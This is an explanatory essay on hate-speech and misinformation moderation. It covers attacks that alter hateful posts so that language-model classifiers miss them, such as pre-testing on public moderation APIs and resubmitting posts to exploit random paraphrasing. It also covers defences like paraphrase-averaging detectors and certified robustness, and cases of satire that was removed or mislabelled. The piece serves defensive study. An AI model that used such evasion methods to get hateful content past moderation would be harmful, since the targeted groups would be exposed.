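Posting limits protect a platform only if the attacker has to test texts on the platform itself. Attackers can instead test on Perspective and Moderation, which are public services with their own request limits. At the free rate of one request per second, Becker and colleagues needed about five minutes to alter a text with TextFooler, so one user could process about 270 texts a day. *HateBench* reports that 21% to 51% of texts got past the real detector when they were prepared on a substitute model and each was submitted only once.

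Human review is a stronger safeguard, because a moderator who sees a validly altered post should still recognise the hate. But user reports come too late to protect the first readers, who may belong to the group under attack, and moderators can read only so many posts. In 2022, bots running a language model made 15,000 posts in one day on a 4chan board known for hate speech, about 10% of all posts there that day. The bots probably faced little moderation, so the case shows only that such a volume is possible. If a detector missed 80% of a campaign that size, it would leave 12,000 posts a day for users to report and moderators to check. Hartmann and colleagues note that platforms have been cutting their moderation staff since 2024.

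## A defence tested on several kinds of harmful content

Platforms can't predict how users will alter text, and defences such as spelling correction and adversarial training each deal with only some kinds of change. In December 2025, Yidong Chai and colleagues published *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, which describes a detector meant to resist character, word and sentence changes at once. Their method relies on the fact that a successful attack preserves the meaning of a post the classifier recognised in its original form. If the detector rewords the altered post, the classifier will probably recognise some of the new versions.

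### Judging several versions of a post

When a post arrives, the detector asks Llama, an open language model from Meta, to rephrase it several times without changing its meaning. The researchers chose an open model because many of the more advanced ones restrict their responses to harmful text. A classifier then scores the post and each paraphrase, and the detector compares the average with the threshold. For a post with score *p*₀ and *N* paraphrases with scores *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the average is

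*p̄* = (*p*₀ + *p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ) / (*N* + 1)

Suppose an altered hateful post scores 0.2 and its five paraphrases score 0.7, 0.8, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.7. The average of all six scores is 0.65, so the detector flags the post, which the classifier alone would have missed.

Chai and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the chance of a correct verdict:

P(correct) ≥ 1 − σ² / ((*N* + 1)δ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the scores and δ is the distance between their expected value and the threshold. With σ = 0.3 and δ = 0.2, the right-hand side is negative for a single score, so the bound guarantees nothing. Five paraphrases raise the bound to 62.5%, and 20 raise it to 89%.

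The proof treats the scores as independent, which is doubtful when one language model writes all the paraphrases and one classifier scores them. If each pair of scores has a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the average never falls below half of σ². In the example above, the formula would then guarantee nothing, however many paraphrases the detector used. The proof also assumes that the expected score is on the correct side of the threshold. This assumption fails if the classifier recognised the original post only by one crude word that the paraphrases leave out.

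### Weighting five classifiers

The full detector uses five classifiers: BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and ALBERT. Each one scores the original post and five paraphrases of it, which gives 30 scores per post. The detector gives more weight to scores with higher estimated reliability.

The starting weights depend on how much the scores vary. If a classifier's scores for the versions of one post have mean *p̄* and variance σ², and the true label *y* is 1 for harmful or 0 for harmless, then

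average squared error = σ² + (*p̄* − *y*)²

If two classifiers have the same average score, the one whose scores vary less has the smaller error. The detector gives less weight to a classifier whose scores vary widely between paraphrases, and to a paraphrase on which the classifiers disagree. The researchers compared the classifiers' average scores and found no significant differences overall.

But a classifier can be consistently wrong. If it gives every version of a hateful post a score of 0.1, the variance is zero and the squared error is 0.81. A small neural network trained on labelled posts therefore uses all the scores together to adjust the starting weights. Its training penalises large changes to those weights.

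### Training the classifiers and the weights

The classifiers and the weighting network learn in turns:

1. The researchers divide the training texts into two sets, one for the classifiers and one for the weighting network.
2. A program alters each text with one of three attacks, chosen at random. The altered text keeps the original's label, and the program adds it to the same set.
3. The weighting network trains on its set while the classifiers stay fixed.
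4. The classifiers train on their set while the weighting network stays fixed.
5. The process repeats from step 2 until the errors stop falling.

Separate sets are necessary because classifiers look more reliable on texts they were trained on, so a network trained on the same texts would give the classifiers' outputs too much weight. A platform can skip step 4 and keep its existing classifiers, which takes fewer resources but gives weaker protection.

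### Results on rumours and hate speech

The tests used three datasets. PHEME has 6,425 tweets about nine news events, and journalists labelled 37% of them as rumours. ETHOS has 998 online comments, 44% of them hateful. The third has 10,319 sentences from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, 12% of them hateful. Detecting rumours means judging credibility, while detecting hate speech is closer to content moderation.

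The four attacks on each dataset were DeepWordBug, TREPAT, TFAdjusted and ExplainDrive. TFAdjusted replaces words under stricter rules than TextFooler, and ExplainDrive identifies the most influential parts of a text and changes them at several levels. The table shows success rates on PHEME.

| Detector | DeepWordBug | TFAdjusted | TREPAT | ExplainDrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One classifier** | | | | |
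| BERT, no defence | 56.9% | 58.3% | 43.6% | 75.0% |
| BERT, adversarial training | 50.6% | 48.7% | 39.7% | 63.4% |
| BERT, one rewrite by a language model | 19.4% | 21.0% | 19.8% | 34.5% |
| BERT, averaged paraphrases | 16.0% | 16.4% | 23.3% | 31.9% |
| **Five classifiers** | | | | |
| Majority vote, adversarial training | 24.2% | 21.4% | 23.6% | 27.0% |
| Averaged paraphrases | 12.1% | 15.2% | 15.0% | 19.7% |

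These rates average an attack's success on rumours with its success on other tweets. An attack that hid 90% of rumours and made 10% of other tweets look like rumours would score 50%.

With a single classifier, most of the benefit comes from having a language model rewrite the text once. Classifying one cleaned-up version reduced ExplainDrive's success from 75.0% to 34.5%, and averaging over several paraphrases reduced it only a little further. Against TREPAT, the single rewrite did better than averaging. Using five classifiers with the averaged paraphrases made a clearer difference, especially against ExplainDrive.

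The next table compares the datasets by the most successful attack on each detector.

| Detector | PHEME (rumours) | ETHOS (hate speech) | Stormfront (hate speech) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, no defence | 75.0% | 68.2% | 70.7% |
| BERT, adversarial training | 63.4% | 63.6% | 65.1% |
| BERT, averaged paraphrases | 31.9% | 34.1% | 42.0% |
| Five classifiers, averaged paraphrases | 19.7% | 26.2% | 31.0% |

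Attacks succeeded slightly more often on rumours than on hate speech when there was no defence, but less often on rumours with the strongest defence in the table. One possible reason is that language models soften crude wording when they rephrase it, as Przybyła and colleagues noticed with TREPAT. Softening a hateful post leaves the classifier less to recognise, while a rumour is still recognisable after its tone changes.

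The datasets differ in other ways that could explain the gap. ETHOS has only 798 training texts and 100 test texts, and few of the Stormfront sentences are hateful. In PHEME, 229 of the 233 tweets about a rumoured Prince concert in Toronto are rumours. If tweets about that event appear in both the training and test sets, a classifier can do well on them just by recognising the event, much as a satire classifier can recognise a publisher.

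### What each part contributes

The averaged-paraphrase detectors in those tables lack the learned weights and the alternating training. Chai and colleagues tested the full detector separately on PHEME, with and without some of its parts. They first used a mixture of the three attacks it was trained on, then ExplainDrive, which was not used in training.

| Version | Attacks seen in training | Unseen attack |
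|---|---|---|
| Full detector | 10.6% | 13.2% |
| Adversarial training for the classifiers only | 11.3% | 13.9% |
| Fixed weights | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| No adversarial training | 13.6% | 16.8% |
| BERT as the only classifier | 14.9% | 30.7% |

Using several classifiers matters most, particularly against an unfamiliar attack. With BERT alone, an unfamiliar attack succeeded twice as often as a familiar one, but with all five classifiers the success rate rose by less than three percentage points. The elaborate weighting improved on fixed weights by only one or two points. The best competing defence, which the researchers had also given five classifiers and several versions of each text, limited the unfamiliar attack to a 15.1% success rate.

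Still, five classifiers can share a weakness. Chai and colleagues cite an experiment by Jin and colleagues (2020) in which texts altered to fool one neural network also fooled a BERT classifier 90.2% of the time. The five classifiers here are closely related, so a more varied group might protect better. It is also unclear how much the method would help the large language models that many platforms now use as moderators.

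### Clean accuracy and running cost

The main results cover only accuracy under attack. On PHEME, the full detector was right 85.6% of the time against familiar attacks and 82.9% against the new one. These figures don't show how often it would wrongly flag unaltered posts, which are most of what a platform handles. A paraphrase could make a joke or a quotation of abuse sound like a sincere statement, so the defence might increase false positives while catching more altered hate speech.

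The detector also needs a lot of computation. With five paraphrases and five classifiers, checking a million posts would take five million paraphrases and 30 million classifier runs, compared with one million runs for BERT alone. The researchers consider it efficient enough for practical use. Even so, a platform might use the full detector only for accounts that have recently had a post blocked, since those users have the clearest reason to submit altered versions. The single rewrite needs much less computation, and its worst result on PHEME was only 2.6 points below the worst result from averaging paraphrases with one classifier.

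### Adversarial training and invalid examples

Adversarial training requires less computation when the classifier is in use, because nearly all the extra work happens beforehand. Its results vary widely. It undid most of the damage that typos caused to the LSTM tested by Gröndahl and colleagues, but on PHEME it lowered the four attacks' success rates against BERT by only 4 to 12 points. This may be because random typos follow a pattern that a classifier can learn, while an attack that searches for weak points can look for those that training has left.

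A defence can also make a classifier worse at classifying unaltered text. In *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification*, Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2020) tested classifiers on Wikipedia comments and tweets after disguising toxic words and repeating harmless phrases. BERT's recall fell from 91% to 60% on the comments and from 72% to 34% on the tweets. The changes rarely hid the abuse from people. Ten readers rated original or altered versions of 200 comments, and the original seemed more toxic in only 14% of cases.

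Adversarial training made the classifiers more accurate on altered text but less accurate on clean text. Kurita and colleagues point out that it also requires the defender to know the attack, including the list of words the attacker considers toxic, which attackers can easily change. The same kind of edit can also affect different words in unrelated ways, so there may be no general pattern to learn.

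As an alternative, they trained a model to restore disguised words from their spelling and context, since "duck" may be a disguised swear word in one sentence and a bird in another. The method doesn't require the attacker's word list, but the defender still has to anticipate the kinds of character changes. It outperformed several strong competing methods against disguised words but remained vulnerable to added harmless text, so the researchers combined it with BERT to use the strengths of both.

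Invalid training examples may cause some of the drop in performance on unaltered text. Suppose an attack alters 1,000 hateful posts, and 400 of them are no longer hateful. If all 1,000 keep the label "hateful", the classifier learns from 400 wrong labels to flag acceptable text. *TaeBench* (2025) addresses this by filtering out invalid examples. This requires a person or another model to judge every altered text before training, and a model that makes the same mistakes as the classifier would leave those mistakes in the data.

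Filtering would also help the detector by Chai and colleagues, because they kept the original label on every altered text in both training and testing. Some of the successes in the tables may therefore be invalid.

### Guarantees against a limited number of edits

Unlike adversarial training, certified robustness guarantees protection against untried attacks, provided they stay within a stated limit. It proves that no such change can alter the classifier's label for a particular text. *CERT-ED* (2024) gives this proof for a set number of edits.

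A simple way to get a guarantee of this kind is to delete words at random. A program makes many shortened versions of a text, deleting each word with probability *d*, and the classifier labels every version. The label given most often becomes the verdict. Suppose an attacker then edits *r* words. The chance that the program deletes all *r* of them is *d* to the power *r*, and when it does, the classifier sees exactly what it would have seen without the attack. If the correct label's share on the original text was *s*, its share on the altered text is at least

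*s* − (1 − *d*ʳ)

As long as this is above one half, the verdict on a two-label task can't change.

For example, suppose the program deletes 90% of the words and the classifier gives 100 shortened versions the same label. We can then be 95% confident that at least 97% of all possible shortened versions would get that label. The verdict is still guaranteed after six edits, when the lower limit is 0.97 − (1 − 0.9⁶), or just over 0.50, but not after seven, when the limit falls below 0.50.

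This defence suits articles much better than tweets. Deleting 90% of words leaves about 70 in an average article from SATNews, the satirical news dataset, which might be enough to recognise satire. It usually leaves only one or two words of a 14-word tweet, and 23% of the time it leaves none. Deleting 60% leaves five or six words of the tweet, but a guarantee against even one edit then requires the classifier to give the same label to more than 90% of the shortened versions. The platform also has to run the classifier 100 times on every text.

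Results on PHEME, where tweets average 21 words, suggest that random changes help little with short posts. Chai and colleagues tested SAFER, a defence that replaces random words with synonyms. SAFER was designed to provide guarantees, but their test measured its performance against real attacks instead. It lowered ExplainDrive's success rate only from 75.0% to 61.4%. Another defence, which masked random words and filled them in again, hardly helped and made BERT more vulnerable to TFAdjusted. The researchers say this is partly because random changes treat all words alike, while attackers choose the most influential ones. A valid certificate covers an edit to any word, but it may cover too few edits to be useful.

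A guarantee that small edits won't change a label can also keep the label fixed when it should change. If deleting one word turns a satirical headline into plausible news, a classifier certified against one edit must give both versions the same label, so it is wrong about one of them. The same problem arises when adding "not" reverses a hateful statement. A paraphrase can keep the meaning but change more words than the guarantee covers, so the label may change when it should stay the same.

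### Attackers who know the defence

An attack designed for an undefended classifier may fail against a new defence only because nobody has adapted the attack to it. Chai and colleagues accept Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule that a system should stay secure even if everything about it is public. Platforms can't count on secrecy, because researchers publish their methods and users can learn a lot from which posts get blocked.

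In *HateBench*, attacks succeeded much less often when researchers prepared the texts on a substitute detector than when they could query the real one. A defence tested only on texts prepared for another detector can therefore look much stronger than it is.

Chai and colleagues assumed that attackers know the detector, but their tests don't fully reflect this. When they compared the full detector with its competitors on an unseen attack, they gave every system the same altered texts, so the attack did not adapt to each defence. For the earlier comparison, the paper does not clearly say whether they ran each attack again on every defended detector. An informed attacker would look for wording whose paraphrases the classifiers also miss, and the reported success rates may understate how often such an attack would succeed.

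If the detector writes new random paraphrases for every submission, someone may also get a post through by resubmitting it unchanged. A post that the detector misses 10% of the time has a 65% chance of getting through at least once in ten tries. A platform could prevent this by storing the verdict on each text and reusing it.

Kurita and colleagues instead tested an attack that chose words from public data without consulting the classifier, and they used similar changes in adversarial training. The defender therefore knew the attack and faced an attacker who knew nothing about the defence. A certificate is a proof that also covers attackers who know the defence, but only if they stay within the permitted number of edits.

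## Satire removed as hate speech

A parody of hate speech borrows abusive wording to mock whoever used it, which changes the meaning of the post in a way that a perturbation does not. A classifier that relies on wording may still label the parody hateful, and so may a hurried moderator. Twitter removed satire of this kind in 2018, and Facebook did so in 2020. People made the decision at Facebook, while Twitter would not explain how it made its decision.

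### Titanic's guest tweeter

Germany's network enforcement law, known as NetzDG, took full effect on 1 January 2018 and applied to social networks with more than 2 million users in Germany. Under the statute, as reproduced in *NetzDG Monitoring 1.HJ2020* (2021), a company that received a complaint had to check promptly whether the reported post was illegal. Companies had 24 hours to remove obviously illegal posts and a week to settle less clear cases, according to *Satire magazine back on Twitter after ban* (Martin, 2018). Fines could reach €50 million.

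At New Year, Cologne's police posted greetings in several languages, including Arabic. Beatrix von Storch, a senior member of parliament for the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD), responded with a tweet describing Muslim men collectively as sex criminals. Twitter suspended her account for 12 hours.

On 2 January the satirical magazine Titanic announced that "Beatrix von Storch" would be its guest tweeter for the day. DW's *Facebook slammed for censoring German street artist* reports that one of the parody tweets complained that German police used Arabic numerals. Everyone in Germany uses Arabic numerals, so the joke made von Storch's objection to Arabic look absurd. Titanic also reused part of her description of Muslim men, so the parody contained some of the original abuse.

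Twitter twice removed Titanic's tweets within minutes, as DW's *AfD seeks to profit from 'censorship' online* (2018) reported that day. The magazine reposted them with pictures showing the deletions, and Twitter suspended its account a few hours later. The suspension lasted more than 48 hours, over four times as long as von Storch's. The reposting may explain the difference, since CPJ's *As German hate speech law sinks Titanic's Twitter post* (2018) says the block came after Titanic republished a deleted tweet.

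The account returned on 5 January, but some tweets stayed hidden from readers in Germany. The Local's *Is a new German law encouraging social media giants to censor opinions?* (2018) reported three. In a statement quoted by the World Socialist Web Site (2018), Titanic said at least five were hidden, including jokes about the Austrian leader and the police.

The evidence is mixed on whether NetzDG was to blame for the whole affair, as many critics claimed. DW reported that Twitter suspended the account on suspicion of breaking Twitter's own rules. The company had promised stricter rules against hateful posts the month before, independently of the German law. But the hidden tweets were marked as unavailable "due to local law". Twitter may therefore have applied its own rules to the account and German law to individual tweets, in which case the suspension could have happened without NetzDG.

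It is also unclear whether software or employees made the decisions. Twitter told CNN that it did not comment on individual accounts (*Is Germany's new hate speech law killing press freedom?*, 2018). Martin mentions flags on the tweets, which may mean that users had reported them. The tweets were removed quickly, but either software or an employee working through complaints could have acted within minutes.

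The case gave the law's opponents a good example. The German Federation of Journalists called for the law's repeal, and DW's *FDP, Greens and Left call to replace hate speech law* reported that three opposition parties wanted a different one. Justice minister Heiko Maas defended the existing law, although Twitter had deleted a 2010 tweet in which he insulted a politician who had written about Muslim immigrants. The law stayed in place, and its complaint procedure was still in force in 2020.

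### The "two buttons" meme

On 24 December 2020 a Facebook user in the United States posted a version of a popular cartoon in which a sweating figure can't decide which of two buttons to press. A Turkish flag covered the figure's face. The label on one button denied the Armenian genocide, the mass killing of Armenians that began in 1915, and the label on the other justified it by calling the victims terrorists. The joke was that the Turkish government could not sensibly hold both positions.

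The Oversight Board's *"Two buttons" meme* gives a much fuller account of this removal than Twitter gave of its own. The Board is an independent body that hears appeals against Facebook's moderation decisions. Facebook must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts but can reject its recommendations.

A user in Sri Lanka reported the comment for hate speech, and two moderators reviewed it. One decided that it broke the hate speech policy. The other chose a policy on cruel and insensitive content, which bans mocking the victims of serious harm, and Facebook removed the comment on that ground. After the commenter appealed, Facebook upheld the removal but decided that the hate speech policy was the right one. It did not tell the commenter, who still had the wrong explanation when taking the case to the Board. The Board does not mention a classifier being used at any stage.

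The hate speech policy banned claims that all members of an ethnic or national group are criminals, and Facebook applied this ban to the second button. The policy had an exception for people who repeat someone else's hate speech to condemn it or raise awareness of it. Facebook argued that the exception did not cover the meme because the sweating figure could be either condemning or embracing the two statements.

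Facebook also had a second exception, for satire, which the user could not have known about because it was not in the published rules. Facebook defined satire as using irony, exaggeration, mockery or absurdity to expose or criticise people, behaviour or opinions. It had once had a broader exception for humour, but dropped it after a civil rights audit in July 2020, saying that it could not define what people find funny in a way that worked at scale.

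In 2021 a majority of the Board's panel ruled that the comment should go back up, and Facebook restored it.

### Context, intent and the minority's objection

The majority judged the meme as a whole and found the user's intent clear enough, even though the comment never stated it. People normally use the cartoon to expose a contradiction, without supporting either option. The flag identified the target, and the user had put a "thinking face" emoji, often a sign of sarcasm, before the picture. The majority also considered the Turkish government's known position on the genocide.

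A minority disagreed. They accepted that Facebook should protect satire but thought the user might have been endorsing the two statements. They also noted that the user's appeal did not properly explain the joke. They thought satire could be ambiguous in other ways but had to make its target clear. They wanted users to state their intent whenever the satire was not obvious, as Facebook already required for images of blackface. The majority replied that satire loses much of its effect if its author has to explain it.

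The minority's rule would be easier for moderators to apply, since they could look for a statement of intent instead of researching Turkish politics. But anyone can add "I condemn this" to a hateful post, so moderators would have to check the statement against the rest of the post, which would require the same context that the majority used. The majority's approach, however, works only if the moderator recognises the meme and knows why the flag matters.

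Facebook, now Meta, answered the Board's recommendations in June 2021 in *Case on a comment related to the Armenian people*. It agreed to publish the satire exception and to finish guidelines that regional and specialist teams would use to judge satire. The guidelines were based on more than 20 consultations with academics, comedians, journalists and others. Meta said it could not immediately extend such reviews to its ordinary moderators, because referring more jokes to specialists could slow down reviews and compete with the most serious cases.

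The Board had also asked Meta to let users claim an exception when they appeal. According to Meta's *Adding Context to User Appeals*, users have been able to add an explanation on Facebook since August 2023 and on Instagram since November 2023. Meta received more than 7.3 million appeals in the first 28 days of February 2024, or about 260,000 a day, so most explanations probably get only a brief look.

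Meta continued to remove satire after the two-buttons decision. In July 2023 an Instagram user posted an invented conversation in which someone makes extremist claims and Elon Musk, the owner of the social network X, replies that he is "looking into this". The user wanted to criticise Musk for engaging with extremists. Meta removed the post under its policy on dangerous organisations and individuals, then restored it when the Oversight Board asked about the case. In *Elon Musk Satire*, the Board complained that Meta claimed to have improved its procedures for satire but had published nothing that would let anyone verify this.

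### Why quoted abuse looks like abuse

Although nobody has shown that a classifier removed either Titanic's tweets or the meme, both are the kind of post that a word-based classifier would probably get wrong. A simple classifier of this type gives each word a weight, adds the weights to a starting value *b*, and converts the total into a probability:

*z* = *b* + *w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ

P(hateful) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᶻ)

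Suppose a hateful post complaining about Arabic has a total of *z* = 2, which gives a probability of 0.88. A parody repeats the post word for word but adds "numerals" after "Arabic". If "numerals" has a weight of −0.1, the total falls to 1.9 and the probability to 0.87. Readers can see that the extra word makes the complaint nonsense, but the score barely changes, so the classifier flags both posts at the usual threshold of 0.5.

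The parody would pass only if "numerals" had a weight below −2. Abusers could then add a word with such a strong effect to any hateful post to get it past the classifier, much as Gröndahl and colleagues did with inoffensive words.

The meme would be even harder to classify. A program that read only the words on the buttons would have two statements that genocide deniers really make. It would miss the flag and the sweat, which are in the picture, and the cartoon's meaning, which comes from how people have used it elsewhere. The emoji is part of the text, but people also use it when they are simply thinking.

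Larger language models consider the surrounding words, and some can also process images, so they have a better chance of recognizing satire. They still have to determine whose view a post expresses. The commercial services that Hartmann and colleagues tested often got this wrong when people repeated abusive language in order to respond to it.

Human moderators can make the same mistake if they see only part of a post. In the Oversight Board's *Poem About Political Protest in Argentina*, Meta wrongly removed a political poem that a user had spread over several images. Moderators had assessed only the image that contained slurs. The Board recommended showing moderators the whole post before they decide.

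### Abuse presented as a joke

If calling a post satire were enough to protect it, abusers would do so routinely. After Twitter deleted von Storch's tweet, she posted what DW called a satirical version. In it, she repeated the insult through sarcastic denial, claiming that groups of rapists were not barbarians, "especially" if they were Muslims, and asking whether that was better.

Titanic and von Storch both used irony and similar words, but their posts had different targets. Titanic was mocking a politician for her prejudice, while von Storch was attacking Muslims. The people Meta consulted made a similar distinction when they told it that true satire does not "punch down". Judging posts by their target is also imperfect, since satirists and their critics may disagree about who the target is, as the Board's members did over the meme.

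Moderators have also left up posts whose hateful meaning was not especially well disguised. About 40 of them found no violation in a post that depicted ethnic Serbs as rats, according to the Oversight Board's *Knin cartoon* (2022). They seem to have thought that the policy banned only explicit comparisons, and this one was implied. In the Board's *Hateful memes video montage* (2024), the caption showed that the user who posted the video expected Meta to remove it for hate speech. It stayed up until another user's appeal brought it to the Board.

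The Oversight Board overturned Meta's decision to leave up two posts in a case about emojis used to incite hostility or discrimination. It asked Meta to check the training data for its automated hateful-conduct systems and to keep adding examples that contain emojis. These examples may help the systems catch coded abuse, but they could also increase false positives if the systems learn to treat the emojis themselves as hateful. The training data would also need harmless and satirical posts that use the same emojis.

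### Meta's current rule on satire

Meta's hateful conduct policy now includes the satire exception. Meta may allow a satirical post that would otherwise break its rules, but only if the post satirises the offending material itself or attributes it to someone else in order to mock or criticise it.

A separate part of the policy allows people to quote hateful speech when they condemn it or report on it. The user's intention must be clear, or Meta may remove the post. The version that applied to the two-buttons meme required users to "clearly indicate their intent". The current wording seems slightly closer to the majority's view, because context can make an intention clear without a statement from the user.

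Under the current policy, calling an entire ethnic group terrorists still falls in the more serious of two categories of violation, so the meme would need an exception. It should qualify for the satire exception because it attributes the accusation to the Turkish government and mocks that government for making it, but only if the reviewer understands that the flag represents the government.

Meta rewrote much of its hate speech policy in January 2025 but left the satire exception unchanged. Schneide (2025), in *Meta removes many hate speech protections*, reports that the rewrite allowed much more content and removed a statement that hate speech creates "an environment of intimidation and exclusion". When Meta removed the two-buttons meme, it had cited that statement as its reason for banning hate speech "even in the context of satire".

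### Who bears each error

Hateful posts that stay up harm the people they target, and some German journalists defended NetzDG for this reason even after Twitter blocked Titanic. Dunja Hayali, a television presenter, described receiving threats of rape and murder. Richard Gutjahr, a reporter who became the subject of conspiracy theories after he covered two attacks, told CPJ that the law finally forced platforms to take responsibility. In a 2016 government survey of reports about apparently illegal posts, Facebook deleted 46% of the reported posts, YouTube 10% and Twitter 1%. Some of these posts may have been legal, so the shares aren't error rates, but Twitter's figure helps explain why the government wanted a deadline.

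Removing acceptable posts harms satirists and people who quote abuse to report or condemn it. Jacques Pelzet, a journalist at the investigative outlet Correctiv, warned that a news organisation could get into trouble for quoting a politician in a headline. He also worried that deletions would make it harder for newspapers to record what politicians had posted. NetzDG may have made such mistakes more likely, because companies risked large fines for leaving illegal posts up. David Kaye, then the United Nations expert on freedom of expression, warned in 2017 that its short deadline and high fines could lead to too many removals.

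A mistaken removal can also hurt the group that the rule is meant to protect. The Board's majority thought that deleting the meme did not help Armenians, since the meme criticised the denial of crimes against them. Turkish authorities have prosecuted people who discuss those crimes, among them Hrant Dink, a journalist of Armenian origin who was assassinated in 2007. Criticism posted abroad therefore matters more than it would if people in Turkey could speak freely. The minority believed that leaving the meme up could damage the self-respect of the victims' descendants and encourage discrimination.

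People with a large audience find it easier to get a mistake corrected, but most people whose jokes are removed have neither a large audience nor the Board's help. Titanic had a circulation of 100,000, and newspapers and politicians took up its case within days. The two-buttons user waited 68 days just for the Board to select the case. The Musk parody had fewer than 500 views, and Meta did not admit its mistake until the Board intervened.

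A platform can also reduce its recorded errors by changing its rules. If Meta starts to allow an insult that it used to ban, a post containing that insult no longer counts as a false negative, but it is just as unpleasant for the person it targets. The American LGBTQ advocacy group GLAAD argued that the 2025 changes would make Meta's platforms unsafe. Meta's error rates could not be used to test this claim, because they measure how well the company enforces its own rules.

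## Satire labelled as false, and satire taken for news

When a platform mistakes a joke for false news, it usually leaves it online and adds a label or a warning. Facebook made this mistake in March 2018 with an article by the Babylon Bee, an American site that publishes Christian and conservative satire.

### The CNN washing machine

On 1 March 2018 the Bee reported that the news network CNN had bought an industrial washing machine to "spin" the news. Reporters supposedly loaded the facts, turned a dial, and five minutes later took out a story that fitted the network's agenda. The same day Snopes, a fact-checking site that worked with Facebook, published *Did CNN Purchase an Industrial-Sized Washing Machine to Spin News?* (2018), which conceded that the article should have been an obvious spoof but explained that some readers had taken it literally.

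Facebook then warned Adam Ford, the Bee's founder, that the article contained disputed information and that repeat offenders would lose reach, advertising and the ability to make money on the site, according to The Washington Times (2018). Some readers also saw a warning before they shared the article. On Friday Facebook called the "false" rating a mistake and promised not to count it against the Bee.

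A better classifier would not have prevented this, because the system had no correct label for the story. CNN had not bought a washing machine, so the story was literally false. David Mikkelson, who founded Snopes, told Poynter (2018) that Facebook's fact-checking tool had no label for satire and that Snopes did not control the penalties. Snopes had rated the story false, and Facebook's system treated that rating as evidence of deception. Levi and colleagues described a rule Facebook had by 2019 that let satire keep its reach.

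Snopes checks whatever its readers ask about, and several had asked about the washing-machine article. Snopes had already checked 13 of the Bee's articles since 2016. One claimed that the pastor Steven Furtick had signed a $110 million contract with another church, and it confused enough people that Furtick published a video to deny it. By contrast, most comments under the washing-machine article showed that readers had understood the joke.

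The warning did not stop the article from spreading. It had more than 22,000 likes, shares and comments by the time Poynter reported on the dispute, over 20,000 of them from a few hours on Friday. The dispute may have attracted many of those readers. The Bee's future articles faced a more serious threat, because a few more ratings like this one could have made the site a repeat offender.

The appeals process suited newspapers better than satirists. SocialNewsDesk's *Navigating Facebook’s New Fact-Checking System*, a guide for news organisations, describes how a publisher could remove a strike by correcting the story or disputing the rating. A satirist can't correct an invented story without ruining the joke, so disputing the rating is the only real option.

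### How many people believe claims from satire

In 2019 R. Kelly Garrett, Robert Bond and Shannon Poulsen, communication researchers at Ohio State University, surveyed a panel of Americans every two weeks for six months. For each survey they found the ten false political stories with the most engagement on Facebook and summarised each in a plain statement. Participants rated the statements from 1 (definitely false) to 4 (definitely true).

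*Comparing beliefs in falsehoods based on satiric and non-satiric news* (Poulsen, Bond and Garrett, 2023) analysed answers from 480 Democrats and Republicans about 120 falsehoods, 48 of which came from satire.

| | Claims from satire | Other falsehoods |
|---|---|---|
| Number of claims | 48 | 72 |
| Average share answering "definitely true" | 7% | 9% |
| Range across claims | under 3% to about 16% | under 3% to about 20% |
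| Average rating (1–4) | 2.35 | 2.41 |

Some of the people who answered "definitely true" probably didn't mean it. In a separate study, an average of 4% of participants gave that answer to false statements that the researchers had made up and nobody was spreading. Sincere, confident belief in the average satirical claim may therefore be only about three percentage points above this background level, though it was much higher for some claims.

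Weaker belief was more common. If 7% of answers were 4 and every sceptical answer was a 2, another 21% would have to be 3 for the average rating to be 2.35. Any answers of 1 would raise that share, so at least 28% of answers must have been on the "true" side of the scale. Some were probably guesses about claims people had never heard.

Satire was slightly less believable than other falsehoods. After adjusting for factors such as education, party and engagement, the difference was 0.068 points on the four-point scale, less than a tenth of the answers' standard deviation. It was statistically significant mainly because there were about 51,000 answers.

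The averages also hide differences between the parties. *Too many people think satirical news is real* (Garrett, Bond and Poulsen, 2019), from Ohio State University, gives earlier results for general readers. Eight of the 23 false claims from the Bee were each confidently believed by at least 15% of Republicans. Democrats were more often fooled by The Onion, another satirical site. Almost one in eight Democrats was certain that Kellyanne Conway, an adviser to President Trump, had questioned the value of the rule of law.

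These figures don't show how often readers miss a joke when they see the original article. Participants saw only a serious statement, without the headline, picture or publisher. The Bee joked that congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez claimed not to speak English when asked about her climate plan, and the survey presented this as a straightforward report. Poulsen and colleagues acknowledge that their wording may have made some claims more believable. But people often hear about a satirical story from someone who repeats it as fact, without the clues in the original.

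Belief was higher for stories with more Facebook engagement, and this association was stronger for satire. Participants disbelieved satirical claims more than other falsehoods, but the difference disappeared at around 50,000 likes, shares and comments. It is unclear whether sharing makes satire more believable or whether people share believable satire more. If the second explanation is right, satirical sites that depend on advertising have a reason to write jokes that readers can mistake for news.

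### Labels that tell readers a story is satire

Ohio State University's *Garrett and Poulsen Publish "Flagging Facebook Falsehoods"* (2019) describes two studies of warnings on false Facebook posts. Participants were more likely to recognise a post as false if it had a label identifying the publisher as a self-described source of humour than if fact checkers or other users had flagged it.

Participants were less willing to believe or share the labelled stories, and they appreciated the label. This may be because the label explains why someone wrote something untrue. A fact checker's warning doesn't explain this, and readers who distrust fact checkers may ignore it.

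The label also made the source seem less credible. This matters little to The Onion, which does not ask readers to believe its stories, but it could seriously harm a newspaper whose accurate report a classifier mistakes for satire. Such mistakes were common when Smădu and colleagues tested classifiers on Romanian sentences.

### Google's advice to eat rocks

In May 2024 Google introduced AI Overviews, summaries written by a language model that appear above search results, to everyone in the United States. When users asked how many rocks they should eat, the summary repeated advice from a 2021 article in The Onion to eat at least one small rock a day, and attributed it to geologists at the University of California, Berkeley.

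Many of the other strange answers shared that week were fake, but a journalist confirmed this one in Platformer's *Google’s AI search setback*. The A.V. Club's *Google’s AI really is that stupid, feeds people answers from The Onion* reported that another joke from The Onion led to an answer that the CIA uses black highlighters.

For its advice about rocks, the summary cited a copy of The Onion's article on the ResFrac website rather than The Onion itself, according to The Journal (2024). Google explained in *AI Overviews* that hardly any serious pages discussed the question, and that one of the few that did was a satirical text on the site of a geological software company.

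Source labels can miss satire that is republished elsewhere. A label on The Onion would not have covered the geological company's copy, and the company probably seemed a good source for advice about rocks. Nobody had altered the text, so a classifier that used only the words would have given the copy and the original the same result. A text classifier could therefore catch copies that source labels miss, provided it had learned to recognise the satire rather than the publisher's name or style.

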